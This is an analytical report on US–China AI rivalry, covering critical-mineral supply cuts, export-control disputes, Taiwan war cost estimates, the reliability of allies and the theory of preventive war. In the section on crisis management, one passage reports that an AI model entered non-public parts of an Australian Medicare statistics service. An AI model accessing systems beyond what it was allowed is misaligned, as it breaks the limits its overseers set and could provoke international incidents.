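Dependence is the share of a country's supply that the cut removes. Replacement time is the number of months until other suppliers can fill the gap, and stock cover is the number of months stored material can fill it. Suppose a country gets 90% of a mineral from its rival, would need 24 months to replace it and has six months of stock cover. It would lose 0.9 × (24 − 6), or about 16 months of normal supply. It would notice little for the first six months, then manage on a tenth of its usual supply for a year and a half.

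The formula leaves out how people adapt. Some manufacturers would substitute another material or redesign their products. A government could ration what was left, which could protect the most important users but would not reduce the total loss. If AI data centres needed only 5% of the mineral, the remaining tenth of supply would be enough for them. Smugglers would also bring in some of the banned supply. If 30% of it still arrived through third countries, stocks would last nearly nine months instead of six, and the loss would fall from 16 months to about 10.

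The result depends even more on how replacement supply arrives. The formula assumes that it all arrives at once in month 24. If it instead grew steadily from zero to the full amount over those 24 months, it would fill half the gap, and the loss would be 0.9 × (12 − 6), or about five months.

But the formula can also understate the harm from a cut, because one missing part can stop a whole factory. A robot maker without magnets, for example, cannot finish any robots, however cheap the magnets are. A Bloomberg Economics study of Taiwan, published by Insurance Journal (2026), uses the supply-chain term "golden screw" for such a part.

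### Critical minerals

China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, but its control over them varies widely.

| Material | China's share of world production | Some uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium (primary, low-purity) | 99% | Power electronics, radio chips |
| Natural graphite | About 80% | Batteries |
| Germanium | About 79% | Fibre-optic cable, infrared optics |
| Antimony (mined) | 36% | Flame retardants, some semiconductors |

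The germanium figure comes from Rhodium Group, and the others are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). If replacing the supply takes 24 months and stocks last six months in each case, a complete cutoff would leave a shortfall of about 18 months' supply of gallium but only six or seven months' supply of antimony. The figures are shares of world output, so a particular country's dependence could be higher or lower.

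Rare earths take much longer to replace. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that new rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to open. If a country that was 90% dependent on China had six months of stock and started a mine on the day of a cut, the formula would give a loss of 0.9 × (96 − 6), or 81 months. That is too high for a real forecast, because other projects are already under way. But new mines alone would not end the dependence, since China also does nearly all the refining of the magnet metals dysprosium and terbium. Rhodium Group expects China to keep substantial leverage until the end of the decade even if diversification goes very well. A mine begun at the end of 2026 would typically open at the end of 2034, so it could affect a forecast for 2036 but not one for 2029.

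China's own demand makes it harder for foreign producers to compete. Its factories buy more than half of the world's magnet rare earths, so a new refinery elsewhere starts with few customers nearby. Since 2020 China has also accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supply of rare earths, cobalt and graphite.

Germanium may be easier to secure. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre-optic cable as an ordinary server rack, and the glass cores of that cable contain germanium. Producers make only tiny volumes of it, as a by-product of zinc, so a higher price does little to increase output quickly. But the small volumes make a stockpile affordable, and the United States, Canada and Belgium already have a small production network. Rhodium Group suggests supporting that network with guaranteed purchases and minimum prices, since the companies building data centres would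 be natural customers.

### The October 2025 controls and what followed

The closest thing to a real test of this leverage came in 2025. China imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April, after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world. On 9 October it announced the much wider controls, which covered even foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on sales of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

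The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and both sides backed down. On 7 November China suspended the October controls for a year. Two days later it suspended a separate December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its own restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half owned by blacklisted companies, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

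When the one-year suspensions were due to end, China extended both, but only for two months. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). This second extension came eight days after Washington tightened its limits on rented compute, which China's Commerce Ministry said violated the two leaders' understandings. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, so the truce could still collapse.

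Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the renewal a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, stressed that China still requires export licences and still bans sales to American military users. These views are compatible. Short renewals also suit China commercially, because a permanent ban would raise prices and help pay for foreign mines, while a suspended one keeps prices lower and leaves investors unsure.

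According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. This is good evidence that threatening to cut supply works, but weaker evidence about the effects of a long cut, because China suspended the October controls after four weeks. The truce has given American buyers a year to build up stocks. If they raised their stocks from six months' supply to 12, the loss in the first example would fall from about 16 months to 11. Companies rarely publish their stocks, so outsiders cannot tell how much buyers have added.

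### What a supply cut would do to China

A cut in chip sales would hurt China more slowly, because chips last for years while factories use up minerals continuously. Chinese data centres would keep running on their existing chips but would grow more slowly.

Rented compute is different, because a foreign owner can switch it off at once and the customer cannot store any. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that it could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China lost that quarter and needed 24 months to replace it at home, the formula would give a loss of six months of its total compute. The American rules of November 2026 are only a partial test of this. They exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according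 to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), so the actual loss should be smaller.

Chinese chip factories also need foreign companies to maintain their machines. If the MATCH Act passed and ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped this maintenance, the machines would gradually deteriorate and eventually fail. China could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which toolmakers need. A test that assumes only one side cuts supplies will therefore understate the damage to both.

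China is becoming less dependent on foreign chipmaking tools. According to Rhodium Group, sales by its five largest toolmakers have recently grown by 36% a year, while the five largest foreign firms' sales in China have fallen by 3% a year. If sales by all Chinese toolmakers grew at that rate from a quarter of the market, and foreign sales kept falling, Chinese firms would hold half the market in a little over three years. But Naura, the leading Chinese firm, makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. A lack of lithography machines could therefore still hold up China's chip production long after its overall market share looked safe.

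### Electricity

Spare electricity helps China make up for worse chips. Rhodium Group estimates that China will have 280 gigawatts to spare in 2030. If Huawei's hardware needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing, that is equivalent to 112 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

The 280 gigawatts are the most China could supply, and its data centres may never need that much. Supplying 280 gigawatts all year would take about 2,450 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of the 9,500 that CSIS says China generated in 2023. Much of the extra power would come from coal plants that now run well under half the time. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of these plants a year.

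Rhodium Group expects this power to be enough to match America's total computing, but that requires American data-centre capacity in 2030 to be no higher than about 112 gigawatts. Rhodium's own projection implies only that it will be under 140. The ratio of 2.5 could also change, because it compares Huawei's system with Nvidia's GB200 and both companies will have newer hardware by 2030. If the ratio rose to 4, China's electricity would support the equivalent of only 70 gigawatts of American capacity.

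Rhodium Group expects waits for grid connections, permits and equipment to keep the US power supply from growing much beyond existing plans before 2030. Advanced nuclear and geothermal plants could help after that. The power shortage limits how fast the United States can build data centres in normal times, but it would matter much less in the stress test's other two cases. If Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, or investors stopped paying for data centres, American companies would soon have more power than they could use.

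### A financial fall

American growth already depends on AI investment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, excluding information-processing equipment and software, the economy grew 0.1% in the first half of 2025. This figure, which CSIS repeats, exaggerates the dependence because much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Without the spending, imports would also have been lower, so growth would have been somewhat higher than 0.1%.

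Share prices are more exposed, because the largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, according to Bloomberg Economics. If those companies lost half their value and other shares held steady, the index would fall by more than 15%. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, so halving their value would cost shareholders $7 trillion. If, for illustration, shareholders spent three cents less for every dollar they lost, spending would fall by $210 billion, or about 0.7% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. Some shareholders live abroad, so part of the drop in spending would affect other economies.

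A crash's effect on AI would depend on how data centres are funded. Companies that pay for them from profits could keep building, while those that rely on new shares or loans might have to stop. CSIS points to OpenAI as an example of a company with a high valuation and limited revenue. Forecasters should therefore track how much of the spending comes from profits. A crash would mean that fewer new machines were built, but existing chips would survive, and new owners could buy the data centres cheaply, as buyers did with fibre-optic networks after the crash of 2000.

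China has less market value to lose than the United States. On 2 January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value. If all four halved in value, their owners would lose about $0.6 trillion, compared with $2.3 trillion if Nvidia halved. Beijing can also support share prices and lending directly, and has set up facilities that lend companies money to buy back their own shares.

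China's financial weakness develops more gradually. The government often subsidises whole industries, so many firms make the same product and compete on price. Total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. About 80% of the competition for state support is local, and subsidies can end suddenly. CSIS reports that a third of industries receive support for only one year. Investors therefore discount the shares of subsidised firms, which makes it harder for them to raise money.

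The weak property market makes this worse for China, because local governments have long relied on land sales for revenue. CSIS notes that investment in technology and manufacturing is helping to offset the downturn, so China's growth also depends on technology spending. Chinese companies also depend partly on American investors, and 286 of these companies are listed on US exchanges. A sudden crash seems less likely to stop construction in China than in the United States, but the Chinese state could keep paying for bad investments for years.

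### A long conflict over Taiwan

The Bloomberg Economics study estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. It assumes that trade between the two countries stops completely, but that neither attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons.

| Economy | Loss of GDP in the first year of war |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
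| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |
| World | 9.6% |

The study adds up losses from chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling markets. China would suffer less than others from the chip shortage, because it could keep the older types of chip it makes for its own use. Its production in the affected industries would fall by 30%, while production in other countries would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips. Disrupted trade would do more damage to China. About a third of its imports pass through the Taiwan Strait, compared with 3% to 4% of American trade, according to a CSIS study reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

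The two countries' losses would be almost equal in dollars. Ding puts China's economy at about 65% of the size of America's, so 11% of China's GDP is about 7% of America's. The war would cost both countries an enormous amount but change their relative strength only slightly, reducing China's economy from 65% to about 62% of America's.

Even this small shift is uncertain, because the American estimate omits the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and the financial model may understate how far AI shares would fall. Both risks are large, and if they added 4.4 percentage points to the American loss, it would equal China's. Such estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. Within four months, Bloomberg Economics lowered its estimate of the global loss by more than a percentage point, to just over 8%, according to *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

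Estimates for a blockade vary more. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) cites an older Bloomberg estimate of about $5 trillion, or 5% of world GDP, which is half of what the same study estimated for a war. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* cites a Rhodium Group estimate of just over $2 trillion, made up of about $565 billion in Taiwanese trade and up to $1.6 trillion in lost revenue for industries that use chips. Rhodium's figure is lower partly because it leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects. The two totals are also not directly comparable, because Rhodium's includes revenue, which is larger than a company's contribution to GDP.

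For AI itself, a blockade would do more immediate harm to the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors while China already makes Huawei's at home. But the United States would start with a large stock of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that it added no compute for two and a half years while China's grew by half each year. Starting from the April 2025 shares of 75 and 15 percent, China's compute would grow from 15 to about 41 on the same scale, still little more than half of the American total.

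GDP losses also don't show how long each government could endure a conflict. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, which introduces a joint study with the German Marshall Fund, describes a failed Chinese invasion that lasts several months. China loses about 100,000 military personnel, and the United States loses 5,000 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. The study assesses the effects on China's social stability and armed forces separately from those on its economy. It also warns that Chinese leaders might attack even if they expect heavy losses, so a high damage estimate doesn't prove that war is unlikely.

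### Which country is more fragile

The answer depends on whether a forecaster wants to know about AI or the whole economy.

| Case | More exposed in AI | More exposed in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut | China | United States |
| Sudden financial fall | United States | United States |
| Year-long war over Taiwan | United States | China |

A supply cut would probably damage Chinese AI more than American AI, because the United States would be withholding compute itself. Data centres need fairly small amounts of most critical minerals, and rationing could protect their supply. American makers of cars, electronics and robots would have no such protection, and they employ far more people than data centres do.

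Those who think the United States is more fragile can point to its retreat in 2025 and to how directly a crisis would affect voters. Eyck Freymann, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that China could pressure Taiwan without invading, using inspections and military drills to deter shipping. He says in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) that Americans with retirement accounts "would feel it right away". This argument is strongest for pressure short of war, which China could increase or stop at will.

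The case that China is more fragile rests on trade. Its factories produce far more than its own people buy, and Rhodium Group argues that China's strengths in devices and networks are valuable only if it can sell abroad. If other rich countries closed their markets, its factories would have too few customers. China would also lose more of its GDP in a war, at a time when profits and property are already weak. But closing those markets would require many governments to accept losses of their own, and it would take longer to have an effect than a halt in magnet shipments.

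None of the three cases seems likely to change the answer to Q2, which compares growth in output per worker up to 2036. If the war losses were permanent and employment stayed the same, they would take about 1.2 percentage points a year off China's growth over a decade and 0.7 off America's. With the earlier illustrative baselines of 4% for China and 1.5% for America, China would still grow faster, at about 2.8% a year compared with 0.8%.

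Resilience matters more for Q3, because a government that expects to suffer less can hold out longer. The United States and China each made the other back down over trade in 2025, but neither gave up a core security interest. Both can do serious damage, and neither is clearly better able to bear it, so the stress test gives no strong reason to change the starting estimate of 11–21%.

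## Measuring what alliances add

The United States and China could each expect some help from other countries in a supply cut or a war, and the amount of help makes a large difference to a forecast. The American economy is about 1.5 times as large as China's. The other members of Rhodium Group's G7+ bloc produce roughly a quarter more than the United States, so counting the whole bloc raises the ratio to about 3.5. But more than half of the bloc's output comes from countries that Washington doesn't govern.

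### Rhodium Group's index

In August 2026 Rhodium Group published an index that compares the G7+ with China in eight layers of technology, from raw materials to applications. It converts market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4, then averages these into a score for each layer. The semiconductor score, for example, averages the scores for chipmaking equipment, materials and manufacturing.

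| Layer | Verdict | One measure behind it | What America's partners add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials | Possible new mines and refineries |
| Energy | China leads | China could power more than twice as many data centres as the United States in 2030 | Japanese and South Korean grid equipment |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC has over 11 times Huawei and SMIC's advanced capacity | Most manufacturing, memory and lithography |
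| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | American firms outspent Chinese ones ten to one in 2025 | Sites and electricity for data centres |
| AI models | Parity | Americans built every frontier-leading model since 2023, but people download Chinese ones more | Little |
| Connectivity | G7+ slightly ahead | Huawei and ZTE had 40% of the optical transport market in 2024 | Most radio equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 | Alternative factories |
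| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | No Chinese firm earns over $1 billion a year from online business software | A few large software firms |

The G7+ is ahead in four layers and China in three. Without its partners, the United States would still be ahead in cloud infrastructure and applications. It would probably lose its lead in semiconductors, because it would have Nvidia's designs but few factories able to make the chips. It would probably also lose its lead in connectivity, where the main alternatives to Huawei are Sweden's Ericsson, Finland's Nokia and South Korea's Samsung.

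The averages can hide a chokepoint. Suppose a layer has ten equally weighted products, and the bloc scores 4 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. Its average is 3.6, close to the maximum, even if production stops without the tenth product. The finding of parity in models also doesn't help answer Q1, because it combines performance, where American models are ahead, with adoption.

Rhodium Group treats these countries as a bloc because they have strong reasons to cooperate. It compares cooperation with division in two scenarios for 2035. In one, the partners open their markets to each other, keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks and jointly raise tariffs if Beijing withholds materials. In the other, each country tries to build its own small cloud and chip industry, can't afford it, and quietly accepts Chinese money and parts. The same governments could end up in either scenario, so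 adding up their market shares doesn't show how much they would help.

### Discounting a doubtful partner

A simple way to allow for doubt is to multiply a partner's contribution by the chance that it will help. In high-bandwidth memory, the American share of the market is about 15% and the South Korean share about 85%. If, for illustration, there is an 80% chance that Seoul joins the United States in a crisis, the expected share is:

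0.15 + (0.8 × 0.85) = 0.83, or 83%

But the coalition would never actually have 83%. It would have 100% if Seoul joined and 15% if it didn't.

The average is misleading when the United States needs some minimum amount. Suppose its expected share of the world's high-bandwidth memory is 83%. If American data centres need half of the world's supply to keep growing, the average makes the supply look safe, even though it falls short one time in five. If they need 90%, the average makes the plan look hopeless, even though it works four times out of five. In both cases, a forecaster should use the 80% chance of getting enough memory instead of the average.

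The expected share is a more reliable guide when there are many small partners. If ten countries each supplied 8.5% and each had an 80% chance of joining, the expected share would still be 83%, but the chance of ending up with less than half would be under 1%. That low risk depends on the countries deciding independently, and the same Chinese threat could make several governments refuse at once.

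AI chips need processors as well as memory. If there were a 90% chance of getting processors from Taiwan and an 80% chance of getting memory from South Korea, the chance of getting both would be 72%, again assuming the two are independent. Even Micron's 15% is less secure than it looks, because Micron makes most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

The probability also depends on what "joining" means, so each kind of help needs its own probability. South Korean firms profit greatly from selling memory to American customers, so they are very likely to continue in peacetime. Refusing to sell to China costs them money, although American rules already ban sales of high-bandwidth memory there. Supporting the United States in a war over Taiwan would hurt South Korea far more and could expose it to attack.

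### What the Netherlands and Japan have done

The best evidence of a government's commitment is what it has done when helping required a sacrifice. The Dutch record on chipmaking tools is fairly good. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, recounts that during President Trump's first term the Netherlands let an export licence lapse after Washington objected to the sale of ASML's most advanced type of machine to a Chinese customer. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022. Japan introduced similar limits in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so that September. A year later, the Dutch extended their licensing to two older ASML machines that Washington had been controlling itself.

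But both governments still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese factories, which American toolmakers are not allowed to do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Dutch have therefore gone along with three of four major American requests, or about 70% with the usual small-sample correction. This is a rough estimate of how often they will accept a limited restriction after months of negotiation, not of what they would do in a war.

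The MATCH Act would replace much of that negotiation with a deadline. As introduced in April 2026, the bill banned sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China and named five Chinese companies for tighter restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied its own rules to their companies.

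By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one. Lawmakers had also softened the ban on servicing restricted machines, so that foreign companies could maintain them with American permission.

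European governments objected to the US chip export control bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, a Global Times article that presents the dispute as a growing Western rift. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). The Dutch have the most to lose, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, but Germany also has a stake because two of ASML's main suppliers are based there.

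Chinese state media have an interest in publicising the quarrel, but the EU's trade chief said Europe was ready to coordinate more closely if controls were "agreed, not imposed". The governments disagree more about who decides than about whether to limit sales to China. If the bill passes and the Dutch comply, their controls will look more like America's, but they may be less willing to help. Forecasters should therefore record whether a partner acted before or after a threat.

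### Pax Silica and American AI exports

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). That growth is weak evidence of commitment, because joining requires little. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France lifted its objections to the EU joining after informal assurances that members need not copy American chip controls.

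On 15 November the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They promised to protect sensitive technologies and planned five working groups, but the text imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not the EU, the Netherlands or Taiwan, so the declaration doesn't bind the governments that license exports by ASML and TSMC. It would be better evidence of commitment if a member refused a profitable sale to China or gave up scarce materials to help another member.

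The American AI Exports Program tries to tie countries to the United States through what they buy. Groups of American companies offer complete packages of AI technology, with diplomatic and financial support from Washington. The government has also made some trade deals conditional on following American export controls, which in effect rules out Huawei's AI chips. This pressure works while only the United States can supply AI hardware on a large scale, and Rhodium Group expects it to become less effective if China can make enough chips to export. Customers may also buy American systems because they have no alternative, so the programme's sales can reflect dependence rather than loyalty. The most useful measure is how many gigawatts of American-equipped data centres are operating abroad, since developers cancel or delay many announced projects.

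### What the Fable 5 suspension did to trust

In June 2026 the US government showed foreign customers that it could cut them off from American AI. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone to comply. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 18 days. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

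The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the episode another reason for Europe to become more technologically independent. Britain's AI minister made a similar point about access and sovereignty in Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. When the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, he mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one. A representative of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't".

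Reiners thinks the fear of a "kill switch" is overblown. He describes the order as a hasty reaction and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. But a buyer who loses the service may care little about the motive.

European researchers disagree about how Europe should secure access to capable AI models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe could not match Mythos or Fable, and would secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Rieck's approach would reduce Europe's dependence on the United States but could divide European money and compute between rival projects. Röttger's would keep the European and American economies closer and give Europe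 more to bargain with.

There is less evidence that customers changed their behaviour. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that Chinese models' share of business text on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, peaked at 46% in June, up from 4.5% a year earlier. But it also reports that their share had been above 30% every week since 8 February, four months before the suspension. Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones, which probably explains most of the rise. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily.

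According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, citing the Financial Times, businesses worried less about further restrictions after the relaunch and more about price and performance. Much of this evidence concerns American companies, so it can't rule out a larger loss of trust abroad. So far the damage is clearer in what governments say and plan than in what businesses buy. A second suspension would be a stronger reason to lower our estimate of the odds that partners will rely on American AI.

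### How well CoCom held together

The closest precedent for a coalition that limits a rival's technology is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined in 1952. It had no founding treaty and made decisions unanimously, yet it lasted until 1994.

The members agreed more easily on weapons-related technology than on wider economic pressure. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno describes how Washington often wanted broader restrictions than its allies, who cut the lists sharply in 1954. Britain dropped the tougher controls on China in 1957, and other members followed.

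An attempt to impose American rules abroad ended even sooner. In June 1982 President Reagan extended US controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the measures in November. The MATCH Act risks similar resistance, although the Dutch toolmaker depends heavily on American parts and customers, so defiance would hurt its business.

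Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian company supplied the control equipment. The public learned of the sale only in 1987. A coalition can therefore appear to be working for years while a member's companies break its rules.

Today's coalition is harder to hold together in two respects. America's partners trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union, and most European governments don't see China as the kind of threat that Soviet forces across a European border posed. But a few companies make all the most important chipmaking tools, so Washington needs the agreement of only two or three governments to control them. CoCom lasted 45 years, so it is reasonable to expect that narrow controls on those tools will last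 too, with disputes and leaks. CoCom's record gives much less support to a forecast that the whole G7+ will close its markets to China.

### China's partners

China needs allies less than the United States does. Rhodium Group considers it the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all eight layers. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, and most of its influence over AI abroad comes from the products it sells or gives away.

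Chinese open-weight models had more than 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, or 41% of the total, compared with about 1.6 billion, or 31%, for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion. But these figures exclude closed services such as ChatGPT. Among the 20 most visited AI websites, Western companies' sites had more than 15 billion visits and Chinese ones about a billion. Downloads also give the Chinese government little power over users, since it cannot recall the models, and many companies use several and can switch between them.

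Network equipment creates longer dependence because operators keep it for years and need the supplier's parts and updates. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have had about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. Rhodium Group expects countries outside China and the G7+ to have 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions by 2030, more than China and the G7+ combined. China is weaker in undersea cables. Its companies installed about a tenth of the new total between 2020 and 2024, concentrating on links to developing countries.

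Estimates of China's strength should discount these customers in the same way as America's partners. A Brazilian operator that buys Huawei radios has not promised to help China in a crisis, and could still buy Nvidia chips. Joining a diplomatic organization is also weak evidence of commitment. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. It could appeal to countries that have little influence over American-led groups. Members would show real commitment if they paid for shared computing or adopted common technical standards that favoured Chinese systems.

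Russia is probably China's most useful partner in a long conflict, because it can send oil and gas overland, where a naval blockade can't stop them. But it can add very little to China's AI industry. American officials estimated that Russia got about 90% of its imported microelectronics from China in 2023. China's support for Russia also has limits. In 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia after Washington threatened to punish banks that helped the Russian arms industry.

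### Odds for each kind of help

The following odds are judgements for an important American partner such as Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

| Kind of help | Rough probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps supplying American companies for a year in peacetime | 95% or more | The sales are very profitable |
| Accepts a new, narrow limit on sales to China within a year | 70% | The Dutch and Japanese record on chipmaking tools |
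| Accepts heavy losses to support the United States in a war over Taiwan | 50% | Little comparable evidence |

For Q1, allies help most by supplying memory, processors and chipmaking tools. The 40% starting estimate is based on a record that already includes this supply, so a forecaster should not add anything for its continuation. A new limit on chipmaking tools would justify raising the estimate slightly, because it would slow China's attempt to make more of its own chips. The forecast for Q2 hardly changes, because partners affect growth in output per worker much less than China's room to catch up does.

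Allies have two opposite effects on Q3. They would make an embargo against China more painful, but America's core interests include defending its treaty allies, so every alliance also gives Beijing another position to attack. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, so the estimate can stay at 11–21%. If an ally made its own deal with Beijing, the United States would be weaker, but that alone would not change the answer to Q3.

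## Judging crisis management

A lead in models, a stockpile of minerals and good relations with allies all take years to build, and a war could make them worthless in weeks. Suppose that by 2030 the United States has the best models and most of the world's compute, and a quarrel over ships bound for Taiwan turns into fighting. American companies lose TSMC's processors, and both economies shrink by several percent. Nobody could have forecast these losses by comparing the two countries' models. A lead also doesn't protect a country from such a crisis, because a large one gives its rival a stronger reason to act before it is too late.

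AI could also start a crisis by accident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was a mistake or an attack.

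### Attacking to stop a rival's advance

War harms both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. But a settlement with a rising power may not last. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer a war now to a worse settlement later.

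Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe applied this logic to new military technologies in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). In their model, when one country has a technology and its rival may soon get it, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Multiplying these three factors is a crude way to show why each matters, as in the illustrative figures below.

| Shift in power | Loss per year | Chance the rival succeeds | Years the advantage lasts | Expected loss |
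|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, likely and durable | 5 | 60% | 10 | 30 |
| Smaller | 2 | 60% | 10 | 12 |
| Less likely | 5 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Shorter | 5 | 60% | 2 | 6 |

If a war would mean a loss of 20 units, attacking makes sense only in the top row, and only if the attack is likely enough to stop the rival's programme. With a 50% chance of stopping it, the attack would save 15 units on average, less than the 20 lost in the war.

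For AI, the weakest assumption is that a lead will last. Rivals have usually matched leads in models within months, so a government that expected to catch up again would have little reason to fight. A government that believed the lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage would see much more reason to fight, even if it was wrong. Forecasters should therefore track what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about the lead, as well as how long it is.

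Bas and Coe also considered the case in which neither country has the technology yet, which is closer to the current situation with AGI. War is then more likely if one country has a much better chance of getting it first, and if both expect a war once one of them has it. Their later article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), adds that a government sees its rival's progress only imperfectly, and attacks when it believes success is near. Progress towards AGI would be harder to detect than progress towards a bomb, so a government could miss its chance to attack or attack because of a false alarm.

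Governments have carried out preventive attacks, but only against weaker targets. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither government attacked. China's arsenal is far larger today, so an attack on its data centres would be much riskier.

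### When a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

Short of war, each government still has to decide how fast to develop AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when two countries could agree to go slowly. Each country chooses a cautious or an accelerated programme without knowing what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them ends up building AGI. Four quantities decide the result:

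- **A** is the value of building AGI first.
- **B** is the value of coming second and adopting the other country's AGI.
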